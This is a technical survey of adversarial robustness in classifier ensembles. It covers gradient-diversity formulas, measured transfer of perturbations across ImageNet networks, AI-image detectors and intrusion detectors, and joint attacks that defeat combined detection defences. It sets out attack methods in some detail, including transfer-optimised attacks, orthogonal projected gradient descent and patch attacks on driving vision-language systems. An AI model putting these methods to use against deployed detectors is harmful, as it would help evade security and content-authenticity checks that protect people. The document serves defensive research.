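Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove the same formula using the required drop in each model's score instead of the margin. The table gives the required perturbation size in multiples of m, the size needed to fool one model.

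| Number of models | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 3.03 | 10.00 |
| Limit as N grows | 1.41 | 3.16 | none |

Three models with orthogonal gradients make the attacker's perturbation 73% larger, and three with a cosine of 0.5 make it 22% larger. If the cosine ρ is positive, the required perturbation never exceeds m/√ρ, however many models the defender adds.

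A rough comparison with real networks shows that adding models helps only modestly. In DNR's tests, an L2 change of 0.2 was enough to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 network on 58% of pictures. If 0.2 is a typical margin, it would take seven models with orthogonal gradients to withstand an L2 change of 0.5, and 25 to withstand a change of 1. If the cosines between gradients were above 0.16, no number of models could withstand even a change of 0.5.

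The formula also shows why diverse gradients alone do not make an ensemble robust. Adam and Speciel compare three ordinary models with three identical copies of a model trained extensively on attacked pictures. The copies have no diversity but may well be harder to fool. If their margin is three times the ordinary models' margin m, the attacker needs a perturbation of 3m, against 1.73m for ordinary models with orthogonal gradients.

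Some combiners can be fooled with a smaller perturbation, because the attacker need not fool every model. Fooling two out of three is enough to win a majority vote, which takes a perturbation of size 1.41m at ρ = 0. Dabouei and colleagues point out that an attacker will also pick the models that are easiest to fool, those whose scores change fastest.

Protection also depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. If two models use entirely different pixels, their gradients are orthogonal, and fooling both takes a perturbation 41% larger in L2 than fooling one. Under an L-infinity limit, however, the attacker can change both models' pixels by the full ε, so fooling both requires no larger ε than fooling the harder one. Small cosines between gradients are therefore weaker evidence of protection under the L-infinity limits that most CIFAR-10 tests use.

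*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) shows that an attacker can efficiently search for a perturbation that fools a few linear classifiers at once. With ten classes, N classifiers divide the space of pictures into at most 10ᴺ regions according to the labels they give, or 1,000 regions for three classifiers, and the attacker can search each region efficiently. The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, only when the number of classifiers grows with the number of pixels. Even then, if some perturbation within the limit fools a whole set of two-class linear classifiers, ordinary gradient descent on a weighted sum of their losses will get as close to a solution as the attacker likes.

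### When the gradients are opposed

If ρ is negative, the gradients partly cancel, and the perturbation needed to fool every model grows quickly as ρ falls. For three models, its size is 2.45m at ρ = −0.25 and 3.87m at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = −0.5 the three gradients sum to zero, and no perturbation of any size can fool all three models, because whatever lowers one margin raises another. For N models this happens at ρ = −1/(N − 1), which is also the lowest cosine that all pairs can share. Two gradients can therefore be exactly opposed, but the pairwise cosines of ten gradients can't all be below −0.11.

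Adam and Speciel use "diversity condition" to mean that no direction lowers the confidence of all the models. Kariyappa and Qureshi similarly describe a cosine of −1 between two models' gradients as ideal. *TRS* (2021) objects that opposed gradients make the two models contradictory instead of diverse, and that this disrupts what they learn.

The objection is decisive for linear models. Suppose every model correctly labels a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. Each model's margin for "cat" is then positive at the first picture and negative at the second. A linear model's margin changes at a constant rate along the straight line between them, so moving in that direction lowers every model's margin, and the diversity condition can't hold. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove the stronger result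 that, when a linear model can separate two classes, a single direction works against every linear model that separates the training set, and for every training picture of a given class. They also extend this to certain two-layer neural networks.

These results guarantee a shared direction, but the perturbation along it may be large. Going all the way from a cat to a dog changes what the picture shows, so the new picture is not an adversarial example. A neural network's gradient can also change along the way, so two networks could have opposed gradients near the cat and still agree about the dog. Those opposed gradients might protect pictures close to the cat.

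An attacker with access to the models can add up their gradients to compute a direction that lowers every model's confidence, even if such directions are rare. Adam and Speciel calculate that, with orthogonal gradients, only one direction in 2ᴺ lowers the confidence of all N models, which is 12.5% of directions for three models and about 0.1% for ten.

### Where linearity fails

A gradient describes a network's behaviour only near the image where it is calculated, so two models can have orthogonal gradients and still make nearly the same mistakes. *TRS* gives an example in which one decision boundary zigzags closely around another, and their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. The paper also reports on an ensemble trained only to have orthogonal gradients. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, it was 66.2% accurate against single-step FGSM but 0.0% accurate against multi-step PGD.

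Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, add curvature to the calculation. Their constant β limits how much the gradient of any class score can change per unit of distance. For N equally weighted models with the margins and gradients used above, the averaged prediction is certain to withstand every perturbation smaller than r if

r · (length of the summed gradients) + βNr² ≤ Nm

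and certain not to if the left side still exceeds Nm when the β term is subtracted instead of added. With β = 0, the two conditions meet at the linear formula. With three models, m = 1, ρ = 0 and β = 0.05, the smallest perturbation that fools the average lies somewhere between 1.53 and 2.12, instead of at exactly 1.73. If β is 0.1, the theorem guarantees safety up to 1.40 but can't show that any larger perturbation succeeds.

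Ordinary networks curve so sharply that the guarantee shrinks to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore smooth the ensemble by adding random noise to many copies of the picture and taking the most common answer.

Curvature also appears in the upper limit that *TRS* proves for transfer. The chance that a targeted attack fools both of two models is at most

(sum of the models' average losses) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

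as long as the denominator is positive. Here ℓ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's target class on a clean picture, B is the greatest length of a loss gradient, and S is the largest cosine between the two models' loss gradients on any input. In this formula β limits how fast the loss gradients change. The argument seems to hold for any direction of attack, so it should also limit an attacker who targets both models.

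The following made-up example uses average losses that sum to 0.1, and ℓ = 5.

| Pair of models | εB | βε² | Upper limit on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gradient directions (S = 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Orthogonal gradients (S = 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Orthogonal gradients, more curved | 2 | 1.5 | none |
| Same directions, gradients half as long | 1 | 0.5 | 4% |

Orthogonal gradients cut the limit by about half, but only if the models are smooth. In this example, making each model half as sensitive helps more, even with no diversity. S is a maximum over all possible inputs, which nobody can measure for a real network. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses the average cosine instead, which researchers can estimate from a sample.

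### Whether accurate models must share weaknesses

There is also a theoretical reason to expect joint vulnerability between any two accurate models, whatever their design. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function generates pictures from a list of d random numbers. When d is large, most pictures lie close to a boundary of any classifier, because random points in high dimensions crowd near the edges of large regions. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of pictures, and no class is too common, the share of pictures for which one perturbation of L2 size η changes both answers is at least

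1 − 1.25 · exp(−η²/2) − 2δ

when the function never stretches distances. With η = 2 and δ = 5%, this is 73%, compared with 83% for a single classifier. If d is 1,000, a typical picture has a length of about 32 on the same scale, so the perturbation is only about 6% of it.

The two classifiers may change to different wrong classes, and a second stage could still detect that difference. The assumption that natural pictures come from a smooth function of this kind is also doubtful. Fawzi and colleagues observe that their theorem applies to human vision too, so if people resist small perturbations, the assumption must be false.

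Certification gives more direct evidence about particular models. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the system's answer to a given picture, so it holds even against attackers who know everything about the system. At an L2 perturbation size of 1.5, Yang and colleagues certified 21.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures for one smoothed model and 24.2% for an average of three. Training the three for diversity and larger margins raised this to 30.3%. An ordinary ensemble therefore gained very little, though certificates can understate robustness because some safe pictures are hard to prove safe.

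Jonas and Evans had better results on MNIST, at an L-infinity ε of 0.1. They certified 72.7% of images for a single model trained to be robust on all ten digits. They then trained ten models, each to be robust on a different digit, and certified 85.4% under a rule that rejects any image on which the models disagree. On clean images, the rule rejected 9.7% and mislabelled 0.1%. Specialised models suit this rule because one robust model is enough to prevent a unanimous wrong answer. They suit a majority vote much less well. With five models that each specialised in two digits, checking the models one by one certified almost nothing, since this check needs at least three of the five to be robust on the same image. All the networks were small, and the method was too slow for larger ones.

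## How often one perturbation fools several models

The diversity argument assumes that a perturbation made for one model often fails on another. To test this, a researcher attacks one model, shows the attacked pictures to a second and counts the second model's mistakes. Results since 2013 range from almost no transfer to almost complete transfer, depending mostly on the size of the perturbation, the method of attack and how closely the models are related.

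### The first measurements

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half. They trained networks 1 and 2, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network 3, which had the same layer sizes as network 1, on the second. For each network, they looked for the smallest perturbations that would fool it on test digits, then tested all three networks on the perturbed digits. The table gives the percentage of digits each network mislabelled and the size of the perturbations, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

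| Attack made on | Size | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Network 2 | 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Network 1, enlarged | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Network 2, enlarged | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Network 3, enlarged | 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The smallest perturbations rarely transferred. Five of the six cross-network figures are below 9%, and the networks mislabelled about 2% of digits even without a perturbation. Enlarging the same perturbations to 0.1, an L2 size of 2.8, raised transfer to between 96% and 98% for the two networks that shared training data, and to between 22% and 50% for pairs that did not. The base classifiers in a stack usually learn from the same pictures, so they more closely resemble the pair that shared training data, though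 these networks were tiny by modern standards.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot and colleagues, extended the finding beyond neural networks. They devised attacks on support vector machines and decision trees, and found that the attacked inputs largely transferred between models of the same kind, between different kinds, and to ensembles. They also used transfer to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Goodfellow points out that an attacker who trains a substitute model on their own data relies partly on luck. An attacker who instead trains it to copy the target's answers can improve the transfer rate with more effort.

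### Four models against a fifth

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first extensive test on large photographs. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, which were VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet with 50, 101 and 152 layers. All five labelled the 100 test pictures correctly before the attack.

The researchers first attacked each network alone and tested the resulting pictures on the other four. They then attacked four networks together, by maximising the loss of their averaged confidence vector, and tested the resulting pictures on the fifth. They also ran targeted versions of both attacks, using a target label far in meaning from the true one.

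| Network tested | Accuracy, attack on one other network | Accuracy, attack on the other four | Target label given, attack on one | Target label given, attack on four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19–39% | 0% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 13–38% | 1% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 17–34% | 2% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 19–21% | 6% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 5–18% | 5% | 1% | 11% |

An untargeted attack on four networks reduced the accuracy of each to 0%, and reduced the accuracy of a fifth network, which the attacker had not used, to between 0% and 6%. The perturbations were smaller than those made on a single network, with a root-mean-square change of about 17 on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with about 23.

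Both sizes are large by current standards, since an L-infinity limit of 8/255 caps the root-mean-square change at 8. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2, the attacks still fooled the network they were made on but did not transfer well. The choice of networks also favoured the attacker, because whenever a ResNet was held out, two of the four networks used to make the attack were also ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no similar network among the four, kept slightly more accuracy when held out.

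The last two columns matter for a stack that rejects any disagreement, because an attacker must then get the same wrong label from every network. Targeted perturbations built on one network almost never made another network choose the intended wrong label. Those built on four networks did so fairly often, but they used larger changes, of about 30. Fooled networks can disagree in many ways when there are 1,000 classes, but detectors with only two possible answers always agree when fooled, because there is only one wrong answer.

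### Why perturbations transfer

Liu and colleagues also found that the cosines between the networks' gradients were all close to zero. This is puzzling at first, because orthogonal gradients prevented all transfer between the linear models in the two-pixel example.

The size of a perturbation may partly explain whether it fools several models or only one. Suppose two linear models have the same margin m, and their gradients have length 1 and cosine ρ. Moving a distance t against the first gradient lowers the first margin by t and the second by ρt. The first model fails at t = m and the second at t = m/ρ. With a cosine of only 0.1, a perturbation ten times larger than needed to fool the first model fools both. The perturbations that transferred well between the ImageNet networks were more than ten times the size of those that mostly fooled only their own network, so even slightly related gradients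 might have been enough for them to transfer.

The other part of the explanation is that networks are not linear. Liu and colleagues took one photograph, moved it along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped where each of five networks stopped giving the right label. The boundaries lined up closely, but VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region, where it gave the wrong label and the other networks did not. An attack that stops inside such a hole fools only VGG-16, while one that continues to the outer boundary is likely to fool the others too.

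The simplest explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models is that the models have similar decision boundaries. Goodfellow gives the example of two logistic regression models that were trained on different samples of handwritten 3s and 7s but learned similar weights, and so have similar adversarial examples. If so, base classifiers that share training data will disagree mainly about images in the narrow gaps between their boundaries. A stack should therefore catch many attacks that barely cross one classifier's boundary but few that go well past it. SFAD's mismatch alarm showed this pattern with DeepFool and PGD on CIFAR-10.

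*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Tramèr and colleagues, attributes transfer to overlap between the many directions in which an attacker can move a picture to fool each network. If so, one attack's failure to transfer is weak evidence that a stack is secure, since other directions might fool all its members. Adding a model should shrink the set of shared directions, but if every member learns from the same pictures, there is no particular reason to expect the set to become empty.

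Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the weakness to the data. They argue that pictures contain faint patterns that help to predict the class, although people don't notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. To test this, they perturbed pictures towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained useful information about the classes.

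Training for accuracy rewards a network for using such patterns, whatever its design or random starting point. If this account is right, perturbations should transfer often between members of an ordinary stack, and training each member on a different sample of the same data should help only a little. The results from the MNIST halves fit this only in part. Many enlarged perturbations still transferred between the halves, but at roughly half the rate or less, so some of the weakness seems to have come from the particular training digits. Changing the features each network relies on should help more than changing the sample, if the defender can do it without losing too much accuracy.

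### What lowers transfer, and for how long

Different architectures share fewer weaknesses, at least under simple attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. In the main tests, the attacker used only ResNet-50, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, and the researchers then tested the attacked pictures on other networks. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that each network mislabelled.

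| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM (ten steps) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM (ten steps with momentum) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 68.4 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 90.6 |

I-FGSM is essentially PGD without the random start. It fooled ResNet-50 twice as often as single-step FGSM did, but fooled every other network less often. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share.

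The lower rows of the table use attacks designed to avoid overfitting. MI-FGSM carries over part of each earlier step, which steadies the direction. MEF looks for a region where the loss stays high even if the picture changes slightly, so the result depends less on the exact position of one network's boundary. OPS computes its gradients under many random transformations and perturbations, which takes extra computation. With OPS, the share of pictures that fooled ViT rose from 7.5% to 90.6% with the same source network and perturbation limit.

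In the reverse direction, the best attack made on ViT alone fooled the other normally trained networks, both convolutional and transformer, 76.8% to 92.7% of the time.

A low transfer rate between two architectures may depend more on the attack method than on the models. This weakens the premise that a perturbation fools only some detectors, even when the attacker doesn't know about the stack. An attacker who can't get a copy of the main network has to attack a substitute, and has a good reason to use a method that transfers well. The resulting pictures may then fool the whole stack. On CIFAR-10, SFAD missed most of the PGD pictures transferred from substitute networks, even though PGD is a much simpler method.

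Attacking several networks at once also raised transfer across architectures, but by less than in the older four-to-one experiment. When Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together, ViT mislabelled 32.2% of the pictures and Swin 65.3%, up from 14.5% and 28.1% when a similar attack targeted ResNet-50 alone. The four-to-one experiment used larger perturbations, and its fifth network was always convolutional. Both differences probably contributed to its near-perfect transfer.

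Targeted attacks still transfer less often than untargeted ones, though the gap has narrowed since 2016. With perturbations crafted on ResNet-50 alone, one method from the benchmark produced the target label on ResNet-50 every time but on ViT only 0.9% of the time. The strongest method, also using only ResNet-50, produced it 41.5% of the time on ViT, 80.5% on VGG-16 and 84.3% on Swin. A rule that rejects any disagreement therefore has more disagreements to detect than the untargeted figures suggest, but fooled networks may still choose the same label.

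Training a network on adversarial images is a common way to make it harder to fool. However, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on networks trained this way transfer better than attacks made on ordinary ones, including to other architectures. Adding such a network to a stack could therefore make that member more robust but also give the attacker a better source of transferable perturbations.

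### RAID: seven detectors of AI-generated images

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured transfer between seven systems that decide whether a picture is real or AI-generated. These are the kind of models a defender might plausibly combine, because different groups designed them and they use several architectures. The labels here follow the architecture:

- ResNet A and ResNet B are convolutional networks based on ResNet-50. ResNet B skips the early reduction in resolution, to keep fine detail.
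- ConvNeXt uses a newer convolutional design.
- Patch also derives from ResNet-50 but judges the picture in squares of 9 by 9 pixels.
- CLIP A, CLIP B and CLIP C all build on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP A adds only a linear classifier to its output, and CLIP B also uses its intermediate layers.

Eddoubi and colleagues used ten steps of PGD to attack 1,000 real pictures and 1,000 from each of four image generators. They computed the perturbations against one detector and tested them on all seven. They scored each detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random generated picture a higher "generated" score than a random real one.

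The table shows the percentage by which each attack lowered the AUROC from its value on clean pictures, at an L-infinity limit of 16/255. These are not percentages of pictures fooled. A fall of about 50% reduces a near-perfect detector to guessing, and a fall of 100% means the detector ranks every real picture above every generated one.

| Attack made on | ResNet A | ResNet B | ConvNeXt | Patch | CLIP A | CLIP B | CLIP C |
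|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet A | 100.0 | 93.3 | 65.9 | 56.5 | 7.3 | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| ResNet B | 99.3 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 59.4 | 9.9 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.6 | 7.7 | 96.9 | 34.5 | 3.4 | 26.9 | 17.0 |
| Patch | 4.2 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 100.0 | 4.3 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| CLIP A | 5.5 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 28.6 | 100.0 | 92.4 | 95.3 |
| CLIP B | 3.8 | 4.4 | 52.4 | 31.8 | 77.6 | 93.7 | 89.3 |
| CLIP C | 4.3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 27.8 | 91.6 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
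| All except the one tested | 73.5 | 87.0 | 78.2 | 54.7 | 86.5 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Whether a perturbation transfers depends largely on whether the two detectors share an architecture. Transfer between different detectors ranges from 0.6% (Patch to CLIP C) to 99.3% (ResNet B to ResNet A). Attacks on one CLIP detector lowered the scores of the other two by at least 77.6%, but lowered the scores of the two ResNets by at most 5.5%.

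Doubling the perturbation limit to 32/255 slightly widened the range of score changes. The attack on ResNet B lowered ResNet A's score by 100%, while the attack on Patch raised CLIP C's by 4.5%. Attacks on the CLIP detectors still lowered the ResNet scores by no more than 8.5%, so the larger perturbation did not make up for the difference in architecture.

This is the best support for the first premise among these measurements. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained both ResNets, Patch and CLIP A on the same pictures, but attacks barely transferred between CLIP A and the ResNets. The other CLIP detectors were trained differently, yet they were highly vulnerable to attacks on CLIP A. Sharing a large pretrained network mattered much more than sharing the final training set. The base classifiers in DNR and SFAD all take input from the same network, so these systems are closer to the three CLIP detectors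 than to a mixture of CLIP and ResNet.

However, architecture does not fully explain which attacks transfer. An attack on ResNet B lowered ConvNeXt's score by 90.8%, but an attack on ConvNeXt lowered ResNet B's by only 7.7%, so a defender who tested the pair in only one direction could draw the wrong conclusion. Attacks on Patch, a descendant of ResNet-50, hardly transferred to any other model.

In the last row of the table, attacks on six detectors were tested on the seventh, much as in the four-to-one experiment. Every detector's score fell by more than half, but for five of the seven, the attacked group included at least one closely related detector. ConvNeXt and Patch had only more distantly related detectors in the group, and Patch's score fell least, by 54.7%.

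Results were more mixed on detectors not used in the attack. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked all seven detectors together and tested the resulting pictures on nine others. At 16/255, seven of the nine scores fell by between 12.6% and 27.7%, and the other two by 62.9% and 81.1%. Random noise lowered the scores of the original seven by about 10% to 16% on average, depending on the size of the noise, so some of the smaller falls may have little to do with the attack transferring.

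A better attack could raise these rates, as it did in the ResNet-50 benchmark. At 8/255, PGD on the other six detectors lowered ResNet A's score by 53.8%, while an attack designed for transfer, which exploits weaknesses common to several models, lowered it by 93.7%. Averaged over the seven held-out detectors, the two attacks lowered scores by 70.6% and 85.7%. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore treat failure on their pictures as strong evidence that a detector is not robust, but don't treat a good score as proof that it is.

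Ordinary image processing can also weaken a transferred attack. At a perturbation size of 16/255, saving the pictures as JPEG files at quality 75 reduced the fall for the held-out CLIP detectors from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. The attack was not designed to survive compression, and one designed for it might lose less of its effect.

The same shared component seems to matter in systems that combine vision and language. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether attacks on one driving system also work on another, using systems in which a language model interprets camera images. Between 73% and 91% of attacks transferred, and Dolphins and LeapVAD, the two systems that used CLIP, behaved alike. The attacks used patches placed in the scene. A patch can change a small area by any amount, so these rates are not comparable with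 those for perturbations limited to 16/255.

### Transfer between intrusion detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, by Huda Ali Alatawi, tested a more varied group of models on network traffic. The fifteen classifiers, all trained on the same traffic records, included neural networks, decision trees, linear models and several methods that combine many trees. Alatawi used eight kinds of attack to perturb records of malicious traffic until one neural network labelled them normal, then tested those records on the other models.

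PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 82% and 88%. Two other attacks averaged about 50%, and the rest did worse. Differences between model types gave little protection. When the test set included perturbed records, a random forest caught 65% of malicious traffic, down from 97%, although it is not a neural network and has no gradients to attack. LightGBM, which is also tree-based, fell less, from 98% to 87%.

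Alatawi also combined nine of the stronger models, including the network used to make the attacks. Averaged over all eight attacks, 60% of perturbed records got past a majority vote, 55% got past averaging and 52% got past stacking. PGD fooled the combined models up to 98% of the time and FGSM up to 95%, while two of the weaker attacks succeeded only 13% and 9% of the time.

The perturbations changed the numerical features that summarise each connection, not the network packets. A real attacker might not be able to produce some of those combinations of feature values, so the rates may overstate the practical risk.

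## Attackers who target every model at once

The nine combined intrusion detectors faced attacks made on only one of them, a neural network, so the attacks reached the other eight only by transfer. An attacker with copies of all nine can design the perturbation for the whole group. The diversity argument's fourth premise is that nobody will do this. If somebody does, the defence depends on how vulnerable the models are to a perturbation designed against them all.

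### How a stack becomes one larger model

The simplest joint attack adds the models' losses and runs an ordinary method such as PGD on the total. In the earlier two-pixel example, this produces the diagonal change that fools both models, which an attack on A or B alone would never produce.

A trained second stage makes little difference if it is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how its output responds to small changes in its inputs. For three base classifiers with confidence vectors p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chain rule gives

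gradient of the final loss = (effect of the pixels on p₁) × (effect of p₁ on the final loss) + the same product for p₂ + the same product for p₃

Standard software for training neural networks computes this automatically, because the whole stack is one larger network with three branches. The attacker can also see from the second factor in each product which base classifiers are worth fooling. In a linear stack with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, changes in B's and C's scores count twice as much as changes in A's, so the attack concentrates on B and C without being programmed to. Each step takes about as much computation as three separate steps, one against each classifier.

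When a defence can reject inputs, an attacker must both cause a wrong final label and avoid setting off an alarm. The attacker can minimise a weighted sum of the losses for these two goals, but with the wrong weight the search achieves one goal but not the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) introduces an attack that works on one goal at a time and removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other. Suppose that changing two pixels in the direction (1, 1) helps to fool the classifier, but any increase in the second pixel raises the alarm. Removing that part leaves (1, 0), which still helps to fool the classifier and, for a small step, doesn't affect the alarm. The attack evaded four detection defences, reducing accuracy to 0% with none of the attacked pictures detected.

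Some components, such as decision trees or a step that rounds pixel values, provide no useful gradient. An attacker can replace such a component with a smooth approximation, or ignore it during the search and keep only the results that get past it. Researchers who leave such a component out of an attack should say so. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) describes a joint attack on a classifier and four detectors, with a separate "adversarial" class for each detector. The attack omits a fifth detector that it could not differentiate through, so any protection from that detector is against an attacker who ignored it.

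Joint attacks can also fail for technical reasons. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), fewer than 7% of the pictures from a joint Carlini-Wagner attack got past both a defended classifier and its detector. However, the attack fooled even the undefended classifier less often than before, and the paper suggests that the joint model gave it a weaker gradient. The low figure may therefore be due partly to a poor attack.

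### Three combined defences, attacked as wholes

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, were the first to study systematically whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They used up to 100 test images that the target network had classified correctly, assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, and measured the L2 size of the perturbations needed to defeat it.

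One of their systems combined three detectors that separate groups had designed to work alone. Gong's detector is a network trained to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. Metzen's is too, but it reads the classifier's inner layers. Feinman's detector estimates how densely clean pictures cluster around a new picture's position in the last hidden layer. The combined system rejected a picture if any of the three flagged it.

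He and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method of adding an extra "adversarial" class, with the score

(D + 1) × (highest ordinary class score)

where D is the highest of the three detectors' outputs and is positive if any detector flags the picture. Suppose "dog" has the highest class score, 5, and the detectors return −0.4, 0.2 and −1.0. D is 0.2, so the extra class scores 6 and the system rejects the picture. If the attacker lowers the second detector's output to −0.1, the extra class scores only 4.5 and the system answers "dog". An ordinary attack that makes any wrong class win has therefore beaten the classifier and all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the undefended network, a rise of about 60%.

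The second system, feature squeezing, is the most similar to the stacks in earlier sections because it compares three confidence vectors. They all come from one network, which receives the original picture, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. Reducing the colours is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, while smoothing is meant to remove large changes to a few. For each pair of vectors, the system adds up the absolute differences between their scores and flags the picture if the largest total exceeds a threshold.

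The system's threshold for MNIST was 0.3076. If the vectors from classifiers A, B and C in the earlier examples had come from three versions of one picture, the largest total would be 1.54 when the attack fooled only A, and the system would flag the picture. If the attack fooled all three, the largest total would be 0.24, and the picture would pass. The designers measured a detection accuracy of 99.74% against unaware attackers using FGSM and a second method.

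The attack on feature squeezing used gradients from only the original and smoothed versions of each picture, because colour reduction works by rounding, which removes the gradient. It then kept the altered pictures that passed the full three-way check, and found one for every original picture. On MNIST, beating the combined system required a perturbation 23.3% larger than beating colour reduction alone, the stronger of its two components. On CIFAR-10 it required a smaller perturbation, 0.601 instead of 0.945.

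That last result can't be true of the smallest possible perturbations. A picture that passes the combined check will nearly always have fooled the colour-reduced version too, so beating the combination should be at least as hard as beating colour reduction alone. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked. All these sizes are upper limits on what an attacker needs.

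The third system, specialists+1, had 21 networks for the ten MNIST digits. One was a generalist trained on all the digits, and the other 20 were specialists, with one pair for each digit. One specialist in the pair learned only the digits that attacks most often confused with that digit, and the other learned the rest. Each digit belongs to exactly one specialist in every pair, so an attacker who wants a unanimous wrong answer must fool ten specialists and the generalist. He and colleagues added up the losses of these eleven networks, and their attack succeeded on every picture.

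The first version of the paper by He and colleagues gives an average perturbation of 2.50 for the specialists, 81.2% more than for a single network. That percentage matches a comparison with 1.38, the figure for the unprotected network in the squeezing tests. If the percentage was calculated that way, the comparison is poor, because the attack on the specialists had to produce a particular wrong digit, while the squeezing attacks seem to have accepted any wrong digit. In the published version, He and colleagues made targeted attacks on both systems and required about the same confidence as on clean pictures. The average perturbations were then 3.87 and 3.65, a difference of only 6.03%.

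Under the linear formula from the diversity argument, fooling eleven models with orthogonal gradients would take a perturbation 3.3 times as large as fooling one. A 6% increase corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88 between every pair of gradients. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that training the specialists on different sets of digits left them with nearly the same weaknesses.

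| Defence | Images | Undefended | Strongest component | Combined | Combined, as average change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 | 0.3% of full range |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 | 17% |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 | 1.1% |
| Specialists+1, first version | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 | 9% |
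| Specialists+1, published version | MNIST | 3.65 | not given | 3.87 | 14% |

The last column shows the change as if it were spread evenly over the picture. The undefended figures differ because the defences used different networks and, for specialists+1, different requirements for success.

The three systems used fixed rules (any alarm, a threshold on the largest difference, and agreement among the networks) instead of a trained second stage, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a trained stage could spot patterns these rules miss. Deep Neural Rejection did have a trained second stage, but the corrected attacks reduced its accuracy to as little as 2%. He et al. also softened their conclusion in the published version, writing that combining weak defences "does not automatically improve" robustness and that a future combination might work.

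### Diversity that one attacker meets and another avoids

He et al. also made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two. The table gives the percentage that fooled each detector.

| Made against | Gong | Metzen | Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Metzen | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| Feinman | 21 | 18 | 100 |

These percentages limit how many examples could have fooled all three detectors. Of the examples made against Gong's detector, 43% also fooled Metzen's and 96% fooled Feinman's, so between 39% and 43% fooled both. The same range is 43% to 51% for examples made against Metzen's detector and 0% to 18% for those made against Feinman's. If an attacker had known about only one detector, the other two together would therefore have caught at least 49% of the examples, or at least 82% if the known detector was Feinman's.

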